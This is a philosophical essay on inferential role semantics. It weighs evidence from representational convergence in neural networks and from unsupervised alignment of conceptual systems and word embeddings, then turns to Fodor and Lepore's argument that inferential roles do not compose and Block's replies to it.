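### Neighbourhoods and the overall arrangement

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on overall geometry. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because it concerns relations between things rather than a single ideal form.

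You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this conclusion conflates two questions. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and depends only on *which* items are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on *how closely* they are related. To separate the two questions, they linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, and counted the links that two models shared. This measure is global but doesn't require the lengths of the links to match. After correction for chance, agreement on the tree generally rose with the models' ability, as agreement on neighbours did. When distances also had to match, both kinds of agreement shrank, and the rise with ability flattened out.

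The separation is useful, but the tree is not a very global measure because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so it isn't surprising that the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across model pairs. The result about distances is more secure. Models match much more closely in which items they group together than in how far apart they place them.

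What counts as "local" also depends on the size of the sample. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, which Koepke and colleagues consider coarse. They think the agreement that survived Gröger's correction was about categories, and that agreement between vision and language models on very small neighbourhoods mostly disappears. But *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) concludes that the two kinds of model share even subtle distinctions that people make. Both could be right, since two models might agree about which of two pictures fits a sentence better and still choose different neighbours from a collection of millions.

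### Matching single features

Two models could arrange their representations in similar ways overall without sharing any particular concept. Researchers might hope to settle whether they share concepts by training a sparse autoencoder on each model and checking whether the features match, for example whether both have one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders that learned about 131,000 features from one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Such differences appeared in three language models, though an older autoencoder design was more consistent than a newer one. They conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather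 than a complete list of the features the model uses.

If two autoencoders trained on the same model share 30% of their features, then a 30% match between two different models is no evidence that the models differ, because two exact copies might match no better. A feature found in both models is better evidence that they are alike. Huh and colleagues mention some evidence for shared representations from vision, where researchers have found individual neurons in different models that respond to the same patterns.

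Comparing words avoids the need to discover features first. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, took 1,456 common words and calculated, for each one, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word then or later. They did this in 23 language models from five families and compared the models using a version of CKA that corrects for chance. Between models from different families, the average score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. When they shuffled the words, it was 0.002. So the models arrange these directions in very similar patterns, although individual words may still be out of place.

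### From shared geometry to shared meaning

A role semanticist might use these results to argue that separately trained models share meanings, at least approximately. The argument is that the models arrange words in similar patterns, that these patterns reflect how the models use the words, and that how a system uses a word determines what the word means in that system. Each step can be challenged.

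The models may agree only because they learned from much the same text. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement about categories. This is a good objection to the claim that models are converging on reality, but a weaker one to the claim that they share meanings. Children in one town share the meaning of "dog" even though this is largely because they hear the same people talk. The objection still limits the conclusion, because models trained on very different text might agree much less.

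Murphy and Brostow tested part of this explanation. When they removed what could be predicted from word co-occurrence counts and an older set of word vectors, the score fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Simple word statistics explain little of the agreement, though subtler patterns in the shared text could explain more. They also used image classifiers that had never received text. A direction carried over from a language model raised the score of the right class, but only 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did. Even these classifiers had learned a thousand categories that people chose and named, so they weren't wholly independent of human language.

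Two networks can also get a high similarity score while responding to completely different features of their inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with correlations of distances in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network to classify ordinary photographs and another to classify copies with a single coloured pixel added, whose position indicated the category. The second network relied entirely on the pixel and did little better than chance without it.

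They had positioned the pixels so that categories far apart in the first network had pixels far apart in the picture. On pictures with the added pixels, the two networks' similarity score was about as high as for two normally trained networks, but it was low on pictures without them. In another experiment, they arranged the pixels in a simple hierarchy, with those for animate things in one area and those for inanimate things in another. The resulting network matched activity in the human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Real data often have such hierarchies, so a misleading match can occur without an experimenter arranging the data.

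The same could happen with text. Suppose one model groups passages by subject and another by layout. If both were tested on recipes and court judgments, they would separate the passages in the same way, but only the first would be grouping them by what they are about. A holist can reply, as Dujmović and colleagues recognise, that if meaning is just relational structure, then matching structures have matching meanings, whatever produced them. But the match depended on which pictures the researchers used. The holist would have to either say that two networks share meanings on one set of pictures and not on another, or require the match to hold across every input that matters.

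The last step, from geometry to use, is the weakest. Take a network with two layers of weights and no threshold between them. For an input *x*, its inner representation is W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible table of numbers *M*,

(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

so we can distort the inner geometry and leave every answer the same. We can also keep W₁ and change W₂, which leaves the geometry untouched and changes the answers. One network could then class rattling snakes as dangerous and the other as harmless, with every word in exactly the same place. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse this independence in linear networks and support the analysis with simulations of nonlinear ones. They also find that networks that still work when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom in how they represent things. If trained language models are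 robust in this way, their geometry may be a better guide to their behaviour than the algebra suggests.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for the same gap in 16 real language models, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on problems they answered alike (0.906). This is weak evidence that models can have similar representations but behave differently, because Usama and Chang didn't correct the scores for chance, which has more effect when there are fewer problems. Just five problems that every model solved gave a score of 0.912. Untrained models scored higher than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612.

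Another of their results is harder to dismiss. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the point where it became possible to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it. Chance raises CKA scores, so it doesn't explain the low one. The models may work out their answers differently, but they also divide text into different tokens, and that alone could make their last layers differ.

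Murphy and Brostow come closest to comparing causal roles. They found a rotation that aligned two language models on 6,000 words, then used it to map the direction for another word from one model into the other. Adding that direction to the second model's activations changed the probabilities of thousands of other words. Adding the direction for "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of an unrelated word. In the middle layers, the pattern of changes had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the pattern produced by the second model's own direction for the same word. The word's direction therefore has similar effects in the two models, as well as a similar position. These effects are closer to association than to inference, though, since adding the direction for "dog" could make "cat" more likely as well as "puppy".

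### How much two language models share

Language models resemble one another far more than they resemble vision models. Herbst and colleagues gave two language models the same set of more than a thousand Wikipedia captions and compared each caption's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. For many pairs of layers, the models shared about five of the ten on average, where chance would give about 0.1. Koepke and colleagues used much longer descriptions of pictures and compared distances only between pictures of the same kind of thing. Six language models from different families ranked those distances almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Some of that agreement may come from the wording of the descriptions, which was the same for every model, rather than from what the models had learned about the things described.

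These results don't refute a full holist, because no two of the models match perfectly. They do count against the suggestion that systems with different histories must have wildly different meanings, or that nobody could say how similar those meanings are. They most help Churchland's kind of holist, who treats similar arrangements as similar concepts. A holist who ties meaning to inference can claim only that the models share much of the background to common inferences. Like Laakso and Cottrell's, all these comparisons relied on pairs chosen in advance.

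## Matching concepts between systems from their internal relations alone

Comparisons that start with concepts already paired across two systems are awkward for an inferential role theorist, who wants to explain what it is to share a meaning and so can't assume the pairs.

Suppose a program receives only the relations among concepts within each of two systems and has to work out which concepts correspond. If it succeeds, the role theorist can say that two concepts share a role when the best overall matching of the two systems pairs them. This definition assumes no shared beliefs or meanings, so it avoids the objection that similarity of meaning presupposes sameness of meaning.

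### Four concepts and a square

Suppose one system has four concepts, a, b, c and d, with distances ab = 5, ac = 6, ad = 7, bc = 8, bd = 9 and cd = 10. A second system has concepts w, x, y and z, with distances wx = 10, wy = 7, wz = 9, xy = 6, xz = 8 and yz = 5. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the two sets, and only one preserves every distance. Concept a is at distances 5, 6 and 7 from the others, and only y has the same distances in the second system, so a goes with y. By the same reasoning, b goes with z, c with x and d with w. If we swap the partners of a and b, four of the six distances are off by 2, and the rank correlation between the two lists of distances falls from 1 to 0.54.

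Now suppose that the four concepts lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, so each corner is at distance 1 from its two neighbours and about 1.41 from the opposite corner. If the second system is also a square of this size, 8 of the 24 pairings preserve every distance, because we can lay one square on the other in four positions, and in four more after flipping it over. The distances determine only which corners are opposite each other. No program could use them to choose among the eight pairings, since all eight fit equally well.

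We can use information other than the distances to choose between the equally good pairings. One known pair of corners leaves two possible pairings, and a second known pair, next to the first, leaves one. If an inference runs from one corner to its neighbour but not back, as from "dog" to "animal", there is also only one pairing that preserves both the distances and the inference. Inferential roles therefore have an advantage over distances here, although nearly all the experiments use distances.

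### Inverted colours and Newman's objection

The square is a small version of an old puzzle about colour. John Locke suggested in 1690 that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. If red, yellow, green and blue formed a perfect square, with red opposite green, someone whose reds and greens had been swapped from birth would judge the similarities between colours just as other people do, so relations among the colours could not reveal the swap.

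Real colours are less symmetrical than that. The most vivid yellow is light, close to white, and the most vivid blue is dark, so swapping yellow and blue would change some similarity judgements. But asymmetry doesn't solve the whole puzzle, because someone might have experiences quite unlike anyone else's that stood in the same pattern of similarities.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that if we say only that *some* relations among things have a certain structure, we have said almost nothing, because any collection of the right size has such relations. For example, we can assign the numbers 5 to 10, in order, to the six pairs that four pebbles form. The pebbles then stand in a relation with exactly the structure of a,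 b, c and d, and any other four objects would work as well.

A role theorist has to specify which relation among a network's states must have the structure of our colour judgements. If any relation would do, every network with enough states would have our colour concepts. The experimenters do specify a relation, such as the distance between two vectors, so it is a matter of fact whether two systems match. But structure alone then no longer determines whether the systems share concepts, and the role theorist still has to answer Fodor and Lepore's demand for a reason to treat distances as meanings. She could do so more easily if the relation were inference.

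### Programs that look for the match

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, wrote a program to answer Fodor's objection directly. They called it ABSURDIST. It keeps a number between 0 and 1 for every possible pairing of a concept *q* in one system with a concept *x* in the other, starting near 0.5. It then adjusts each number repeatedly according to

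N = αE + βR − χI.

*E* is evidence from outside the two systems, *I* is competition from rival pairings, and the three weights add up to 1. *R* is the support from internal relations:

R(q, x) = Σ exp(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) × C(r, y) / (m − 1),

where the sum runs over every other pair *r* and *y*, *D* is a distance within a system, *C*(r, y) is the current strength of the pairing of *r* with *y*, and *m* is the size of the smaller system. If *q* is as far from *r* as *x* is from *y*, and the program already favours pairing *r* with *y*, the pairing of *q* with *x* gets stronger.

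Because the program develops all the pairings together, it can sometimes distinguish two concepts that have the same list of distances. In one example, two of five points each lay at distances 187, 278, 333 and 400 from the other four. The program still distinguished them every time, because the points at those distances were different for each. This doesn't help with the corners of a square, since they all have the same relations to one another.

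To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random in a plane, copied them, added a little noise to each copy's position, and counted a run as a success only if every point was matched to its own copy. With 0.3% noise and no outside evidence, the program succeeded less than half the time with three points, 74% of the time with five and 92% with fifteen. More concepts make the task easier because each one has more relations to distinguish it. With 0.6% noise and fifteen points, the program succeeded in 17% of runs. That is far above chance, which is less than one in a trillion, but two people's concepts surely differ by more than 0.6%.

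In the noisy fifteen-point systems, the program paired 31% of points correctly from internal relations alone. Giving it one correct pair as outside evidence would have raised that to at most 35.6% if it had fixed only that pair. The actual gain was far larger, because each secure pair helps to settle others. The program also did better when half its evidence was internal and half external than when all of it came from one source. Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that theories that tie concepts to one another are compatible with theories that tie them to the world.

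The copied points guaranteed that a good match existed. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, checked whether one exists between real datasets. They built vectors for the same concepts from text, from the labels on a large collection of images and from the labels on sound recordings, based on which items occurred together. They scored many possible ways of pairing the concepts across two systems by correlating the similarities in one system with those in the other. The correlation between a pairing's score and the number of concepts it matched correctly was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

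Some wrong pairings scored higher than the right one, especially in small systems. On a scale from 0 (all wrong pairings score higher) to 1 (none do), text and images rated 0.50 with 10 concepts and 0.945 with 59. Adding sound raised these figures to 0.61 and 0.954. Small sets of the words children learn earliest also did better than random small sets (0.65 versus 0.53), which may help explain how children learn so many words with so little instruction.

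Roads and Love showed that the right pairing would usually stand out if someone came across it, but they didn't search for it among the 300! possible pairings. Most of their image vectors also came from labels people had applied, so human concepts had already shaped both sides of the comparison.

### Translating words without a dictionary

Computational linguists do have to search. Their usual starting point is a dictionary. Put the vectors for some English words in the columns of a table *X*, and the vectors for their Italian translations in the same columns of a table *Y*. The Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection *W* that brings the English vectors as close as possible to the Italian ones:

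W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

The decomposition is a standard calculation that gives the rotation in one step. The rotation preserves all the distances among the English words. To translate a word outside the dictionary, we rotate its vector and take the nearest Italian one. But someone has to supply the known pairs first, often about 5,000 of them.

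Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, matched English and Italian word vectors without a bilingual dictionary. They trained a network, called a discriminator, to distinguish rotated English vectors from Italian ones, and adjusted the rotation to make it misclassify them. Once the two sets of vectors overlapped well, they took frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary and used it to solve the Procrustes problem. With vocabularies of 200,000 words, the method translated 66.2% of English test words correctly into Italian. The best method that used a dictionary got 63.7%, and a random guess would be right about once in 200,000 tries.

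The method also failed badly for some languages. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, used it to translate words from English into several other languages. It was right for 82% of words in Spanish and for 33% to 47% in Turkish, Hungarian and Polish, but for less than 0.1% in Estonian, Finnish and Greek. Using more than a billion words of Finnish text did not improve the Finnish result. Between Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, it was right for 30% of words.

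English and Finnish arrange their words differently, but there was still a usable match between them, which the program usually failed to find. Even for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations, Søgaard and colleagues found that the links between nearest neighbours didn't correspond. But when they gave the program the words that both languages spell identically, accuracy rose to 28% for Finnish, 31% for Estonian and 43% for Greek. Without that help, the program did about as well in these languages as in Turkish in about one run in ten, starting from different random numbers each time.

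Other researchers improved the search. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre's *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018) confirmed that methods with a discriminator often fail in realistic conditions. Their own method starts instead from the similarity in structure between the two sets of embeddings. *Density Matching for Bilingual Word Embedding* (2019) reports good results on the kinds of language on which Conneau and colleagues' method had failed.

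### People's colours and GPT-4's

Gromov-Wasserstein alignment doesn't try to lay one space on top of the other. It compares distances with distances, as in the example of the four concepts, and can therefore match spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, applied it to translation. The aim is to find

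min over Γ of Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

where D_ij is the distance between items *i* and *j* in one system, D′_kl is the distance between *k* and *l* in the other, and Γ_ik is the weight on pairing *i* with *k*. In the four-concept example, the correct pairing puts a weight of 1/4 on each of its pairs, and the sum is 0. Exchanging the partners of a and b raises it to 2. With more items there are too many pairings to try, so the program improves a random starting guess step by step. It can get stuck on a poor answer, and researchers run it many times and keep the lowest sum.

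In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used this method to compare people with two OpenAI language models of the time. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness to rate how different two colours looked, using pairs drawn from a set of 93. They asked the models for the same ratings but identified each colour only by its hex code, a six-character code for colours. As a check, they also calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. The program received the tables of differences without labels, which the researchers used only afterwards to count how many colours it had matched to themselves.

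| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation, with colours paired in advance | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get one colour in 93 right, or 1.1%. Although GPT-4 and LAB had similar correlations, GPT-4's ratings matched almost completely and LAB's hardly at all. A high correlation can come from agreement about broad groups of colours, whereas matching 85 of 93 colours requires agreement about individual shades. RGB's failure also suggests that GPT-4 wasn't simply doing arithmetic on the hex codes. These results are behavioural, since Kawakita and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's activations. The model had also presumably learned from a lot of text by people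 with typical colour vision.

The match is relevant to the inverted spectrum, at least for judgements. If people's colour judgements were so symmetrical that red and green could be swapped without changing the relations among the colours, the program would have had no basis for matching red with red rather than with green.

### Passages of text and pictures

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea from words to whole passages. They worked with embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector, mostly for search. Their program, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors between two models through a shared space. Like Conneau and colleagues, they used discriminators. They also required that a vector translated to the other model and back return to where it started, and that translation preserve similarities between passages. On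 one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to about zero when they dropped either requirement.

Vec2vec was trained on a million passages for each model, with no passage in common. It then translated one model's vectors for new passages, and a translation counted as correct if the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the other model belonged to the same passage. Between models built on different underlying networks, 82% to 100% of translations were correct, against about 0.01% expected by chance. A Gromov-Wasserstein program got almost none right. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, vec2vec's accuracy for such models ranged from 1% to 60%. For translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text, it ranged from 0% to 72%.

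Jha and colleagues reported the best of several training runs. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time. Someone with no known pairs to check against might find it hard to tell which runs had worked.

By 2026, researchers had largely solved this matching problem for text. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) scored each program by the share of candidates closer to a translated vector than the correct one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They averaged the scores over runs instead of choosing the best run. Across ten pairs of text models, vec2vec scored 0.41, little better than chance. A simpler successor, Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025), scored 0.0003, and GeoWarP, the program Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues developed, scored 0 to four decimal places. The models' vectors therefore had enough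 shared structure for a nearly perfect match, even though vec2vec did poorly.

GeoWarP matches clusters of vectors first, then individual items. It sorts each set of vectors into 30 clusters, pairs the clusters so that their similarities agree as closely as possible, and repeats this with different samples. It uses that rough match to pick tentative pairs of individual items, then solves the Procrustes problem for those pairs to get a rotation. It uses the rotation to pick better pairs and repeats the process.

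Schnaus and colleagues mainly wanted to match pictures with captions. Over 21 combinations of a vision model and a language model, GeoWarP's average score was 0.154, which means that in a collection of 1,000 captions, about 154 would be closer to a typical picture than its own caption. The score was 0.236 when the training pictures and captions came from different collections, so that no picture had its own caption in the training data. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 0.0006. Without training on any labelled pictures, GeoWarP could still sort pictures into ten named categories with 47% accuracy, where chance is 10%. It roughly matched the broad categories but not the details, as one would expect if vision and language models are similar mainly in how they represent categories.

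### What a match establishes

A program that looks for the best pairing between two sets will find one, or several tied for best, even if the sets are English words and chemical compounds. So for two concepts to share a role, the role theorist must require not only that the best pairing joins them, but also that this pairing fits well and its rivals fit clearly worse. Schnaus and colleagues found that the usual measures of fit predict success well, but computing these measures requires known pairs. They have no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to match.

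Failure to find a match is also poor evidence of a difference in meaning. vec2vec often failed on text models that GeoWarP matched perfectly. The colour-blind participants are a harder case, because their structures did differ. By the matching test, GPT-4's "red" corresponds to a typical English speaker's, but a colour-blind English speaker's does not. Most people would say that the colour-blind speaker means red by "red", whatever they think about GPT-4. A role theorist can answer that similarity ratings are only a small part of the word's role, which also includes its connections to stop signs, blood and embarrassment. If so, the 91.4% match also covers only a small part of the word's role in GPT-4.

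A good match is still some evidence for role semantics. Conneau and colleagues' program had no dictionary, yet two-thirds of its Italian answers were ones that a dictionary gives. Internal relations must therefore carry a lot of information about what words mean. But information that identifies something needn't be what makes it that thing. A fingerprint can identify one person among millions, but she would be the same person without it. Every concept on Putnam's Twin Earth would match its counterpart on Earth perfectly, yet "water" would refer to a different liquid there. Goldstone and Rogosky accept that their program can match Joan's concept of a mushroom to John's but can't establish that either concept is about mushrooms.

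They suggest that communication requires only that concepts correspond. Correspondence is less demanding than identity, since Joan's and John's concepts of a mushroom can correspond even if she knows that mushrooms grow from spores and he thinks they grow from seeds. It is also more definite than similarity. John's concept of an alligator is similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because his concept of a crocodile matches hers better. Correspondence therefore doesn't require a threshold of similarity between individual concepts.

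However, it doesn't make sameness of role transitive across systems. Suppose that distances in the first four-concept system change in steps of 0.1, with a checkpoint at each step. First ac rises from 6 to 8 while bc falls from 8 to 6, and then ad rises from 7 to 9 while bd falls from 9 to 7. The best match between neighbouring checkpoints always pairs a with a and b with b. But at the last checkpoint, b lies at distances 5, 6 and 7 from a, c and d, just as a first did from b, c and d. An engineer who followed a through every checkpoint would conclude that it had kept its role, but one who compared only the first and last would conclude that a and b had swapped roles.

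## Do inferential roles compose?

Suppose a program has paired every one of Joan's concepts with the right one of John's. It still doesn't follow that they mean the same by "brown cow", unless the meanings of "brown" and "cow" determine the meaning of the phrase. Most philosophers and linguists think that they do. Fodor and Lepore built an argument against role semantics on this point:

1. Meanings are compositional.
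2. Inferential roles are not compositional.
3. So meanings are not inferential roles.

The argument is valid. A holist can answer the charge of instability by accepting similar meanings in place of identical ones, but still has to answer this argument, because it concerns a single speaker at a single time.

### Why compositionality seems non-negotiable

Idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions to compositionality. The meaning of a phrase depends on its grammatical structure as well as its words, since "large horse painting" can mean a painting of a large horse or a large painting of a horse.

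Fodor and Lepore call compositionality non-negotiable because they think nothing else explains some basic facts about language, such as productivity, the ability of speakers to understand indefinitely many new sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television". Nobody has taught you what that sentence means, but you can work it out from its words and how they fit together.

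Another argument for compositionality is systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". If people build the meanings of sentences from the meanings of words, they can use the same knowledge to understand both. If they instead learned sentences whole, like entries in a phrase book, someone might know one and not the other.

These are good arguments, but "non-negotiable" overstates them. They are inferences to the best explanation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hearers have more information than words and grammar. They also know what people said earlier in the conversation and can guess at the speaker's intentions. Systematicity also has gaps, since someone might understand "natural disaster" and "wine selection" without knowing what "natural selection" is.

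However, linguists have found compositional explanations for many apparent exceptions. The same words, "Every girl loves some sport", can mean that all the girls love the same sport or that each loves one of her own. The usual explanation is that the sentence has two grammatical structures. So compositionality is a well-supported hypothesis, and a theory without it needs another explanation of productivity and systematicity.

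### Ten brown cows

Suppose Ann thinks brown cows are dangerous. From "Bertha is a brown cow" she will infer that Bertha is dangerous, so this inference is part of the role of "brown cow" for her. She will also infer that Bertha is an animal, because Bertha is a cow, and that Bertha isn't green, because Bertha is brown. But she doesn't think cows in general are dangerous, or that brown things are. The inference to "dangerous" seems to come from her opinion of brown cows, not from the role of either word.

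Fodor and Lepore argue that replacing inferences with probabilities, as Field did, doesn't help. They imagine a world with many cows and many brown things, nearly all harmless, and a few brown cows, nearly all fierce. We can make the argument exact by comparing two worlds. Each contains 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and 10 things are both. In world A, 9 of the 10 brown cows are dangerous and nothing else is. In world B, no brown cow is dangerous, but 9 other cows and 9 other brown things are.

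| Chance of danger | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| A cow | 9/1,000 = 0.009 | 9/1,000 = 0.009 |
| A brown thing | 9/1,000 = 0.009 | 9/1,000 = 0.009 |
| A brown cow | 9/10 = 0.9 | 0/10 = 0 |

A function always gives the same output for the same inputs. Here both inputs are 0.009 in each world, but the output would have to be 0.9 in one and 0 in the other. So no function of the chances for "cow" and "brown" gives the chance for "brown cow". The argument needs the second world because, as Block remarks about Fodor and Lepore's version, a function can turn two low probabilities into a high one.

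World B contains 18 dangerous things and world A only 9, so we could tell the worlds apart by the overall frequency of danger. We can remove that difference by adding nine dangerous green snakes to world A and nine harmless ones to world B. Each world then contains 1,999 things, of which 18 are dangerous. Of those 18, 9 are cows and 9 are brown. Every frequency involving only one or two of the properties is now the same in both worlds, but brown cows are still dangerous in world A and harmless in world B.

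What is normal for things that are both *F* and *G* doesn't follow from what is normal for *F*s and for *G*s. Green things are common and so are fish, but green fish are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of pet fish, which typically weigh less than three ounces, although neither pets nor fish typically do. The same problem arises for theories that identify a word's meaning with a stereotype, or a sentence's meaning with the experiences that would confirm it.

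### The retreat to analytic inferences

An obvious response is to count only analytic inferences as part of meaning. The inference from "brown cow" to "brown animal" then counts, and it composes because it follows from the role of "cow". The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is synthetic, so it doesn't need to compose. For a role semanticist, analyticity and compositionality may be the same property. An inference composes if the roles of the words guarantee it, and if roles are meanings, an inference is analytic under the same condition.

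Fodor and Lepore accept that this removes the conflict with compositionality, but they think the price is high. Role semantics explains meaning by inference, and now it has to use meaning to select the inferences. It may also lose its connection with psychology. Part of its appeal was that an inferential role might be a causal role in a brain or a machine, and nobody has a causal theory of what makes an inference analytic. Above all, the response needs the distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences that Quine attacked. Fodor and Lepore conclude that the following three claims form an inconsistent triad:

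- An expression's meaning is its inferential role.
- Meanings are compositional.
- There is no principled distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences.

Anyone who accepts two of these claims has to reject the third. Fodor and Lepore thought most people in the field accepted all three. They kept compositionality and said that if Quine was right, the only option was to return to theories that tie each word directly to the world.

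Compositionality by itself supports a few analytic inferences. If we build the meaning of "brown cow" from those of "brown" and "cow", the construction guarantees the inference from "brown cow" to "brown". Fodor and Lepore grant this, and note that Quine wrote little about such cases. But the guarantee covers only inferences from a phrase to its parts. It can't show that "brown cow, so animal" is analytic and "brown cow, so dangerous" isn't, because neither "animal" nor "dangerous" is a part of the phrase. We could suppose that "cow" has a hidden definition that includes "animal", but Quine's doubts about analyticity extended to definitions. A role semanticist also couldn't rely on the guaranteed inferences alone. As Block points out, those inferences don't distinguish "brown" from "blue", since "blue cow" leads to "blue" in the same way.

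Some cognitive scientists hoped to avoid the triad by treating analyticity as a matter of degree. Fodor and Lepore reply that compositionality would then be a matter of degree too, so someone who knew the words and grammar of a new sentence would only "sort of" understand it. That consequence is less absurd than they suggest, because people often half-understand an unfamiliar phrase, but it is wrong for "Mary loves John", which anyone who knows the words understands completely.

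### Dangerous if brown

Block argues that full inferential roles do compose. If Ann infers "Bertha is dangerous" from "Bertha is a brown cow", she will also infer "Bertha is dangerous if she is brown" from "Bertha is a cow". So "dangerous if brown" belongs to the role of "cow", and "dangerous if a cow" belongs to the role of "brown". The role of "brown cow" therefore follows from the roles of "brown" and "cow".

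The same reply works for the calculation. On Field's definition, a sentence's role includes its probability given every other sentence, not just a single number such as 0.009. "This cow is dangerous" has a probability of 0.009 when we know nothing else about the cow. Given "This cow is brown", its probability is 0.9 in world A and 0 in world B. "Cow" therefore has different roles for people who know the facts in the two worlds, so it is no surprise that "brown cow" does too. The calculation shows only that a short summary of a role doesn't compose, which leaves open whether the whole role does.

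Block also explains how to compose inferential roles. The semantic value of a sentence is a pair of sets, the inferences to it and the inferences from it. The value of a word is the set of all such pairs for the sentences that contain the word. To find the value of "Water floats ships", we search the value of "water" for the pair whose inferences all lead to or from that sentence. We don't need to look up "floats" or "ships". Block calls this hyper-compositionality, because each word's meaning carries information about the meanings of all the others.

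In a 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore reply that if "dangerous if brown" is part of the meaning of "cow", then "Brown cows are dangerous" is analytic, which they call preposterous. Block finds no argument here beyond the name-calling. Holists and their critics disagree about this very point, whether "dangerous" belongs to the meaning of "brown cow". Fodor and Lepore also can't dismiss analyticity itself as a confusion, because they accept that the step from "brown cow" to "brown" is analytic.

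Block also denies that an inference becomes analytic by being part of a role. His holism concerns only narrow meaning, which isn't true or false by itself. On an imaginary planet, people call H₂O "water", but water is rare and nearly everything else they call "liquid" is a slippery, fine-grained solid. Their word "liquid" refers to those solids, so "Water is a liquid" is false when they say it. Yet they draw the same inferences with the word as we do, including the one from "water" to "liquid". An inference can thus be part of a word's narrow meaning and still lead from a truth to a falsehood, whereas meaning is supposed to guarantee an analytic inference. This is a good answer for Block, but a role semanticist who rejects the two-factor theory can't use it.

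Block's defense of composition doesn't formally require holism. Whatever inferences a theorist counts for sentences, the words in those sentences inherit them, so the roles compose however many inferences she counts. But the objection about inferring "dangerous" from "brown cow" applies only to a theorist who counts that inference, and she ends up a holist unless she has a principle for leaving others out.

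So inferential roles do compose in the holistic case, which is the one that matters. Block largely agrees, since he says the real issue is holism, not compositionality. The holist must still accept the familiar instability of meaning, but the "brown cow" example raises no further problem as long as compositionality requires only that some function exist from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole.

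### A function and a procedure

Fodor and Lepore wanted more than the existence of a function. They wanted compositionality to explain productivity, the ability to understand new sentences without already having their meanings in one's head. Hyper-compositionality doesn't explain this. On Block's recipe, the meaning of "spacecraft" contains the meaning of every sentence about cauliflower-shaped spacecraft. A speaker who had that meaning in her head would understand those sentences, but only because she already had their meanings there.

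Block accepts this and distinguishes two kinds of compositionality. *Semantic* compositionality requires only a function from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole. *Psychosemantic* compositionality concerns how a person represents the meanings of words and uses them to represent the meanings of sentences. He agrees that only the psychosemantic kind explains productivity and systematicity, but denies that a theory of meaning has to provide it. Possible-worlds semantics, which identifies a sentence's meaning with the possible situations in which it would be true, doesn't describe how anyone keeps track of those situations, and few people consider this a flaw. There could also be speakers whose language had a semantics like ours but whose thinking was less systematic.

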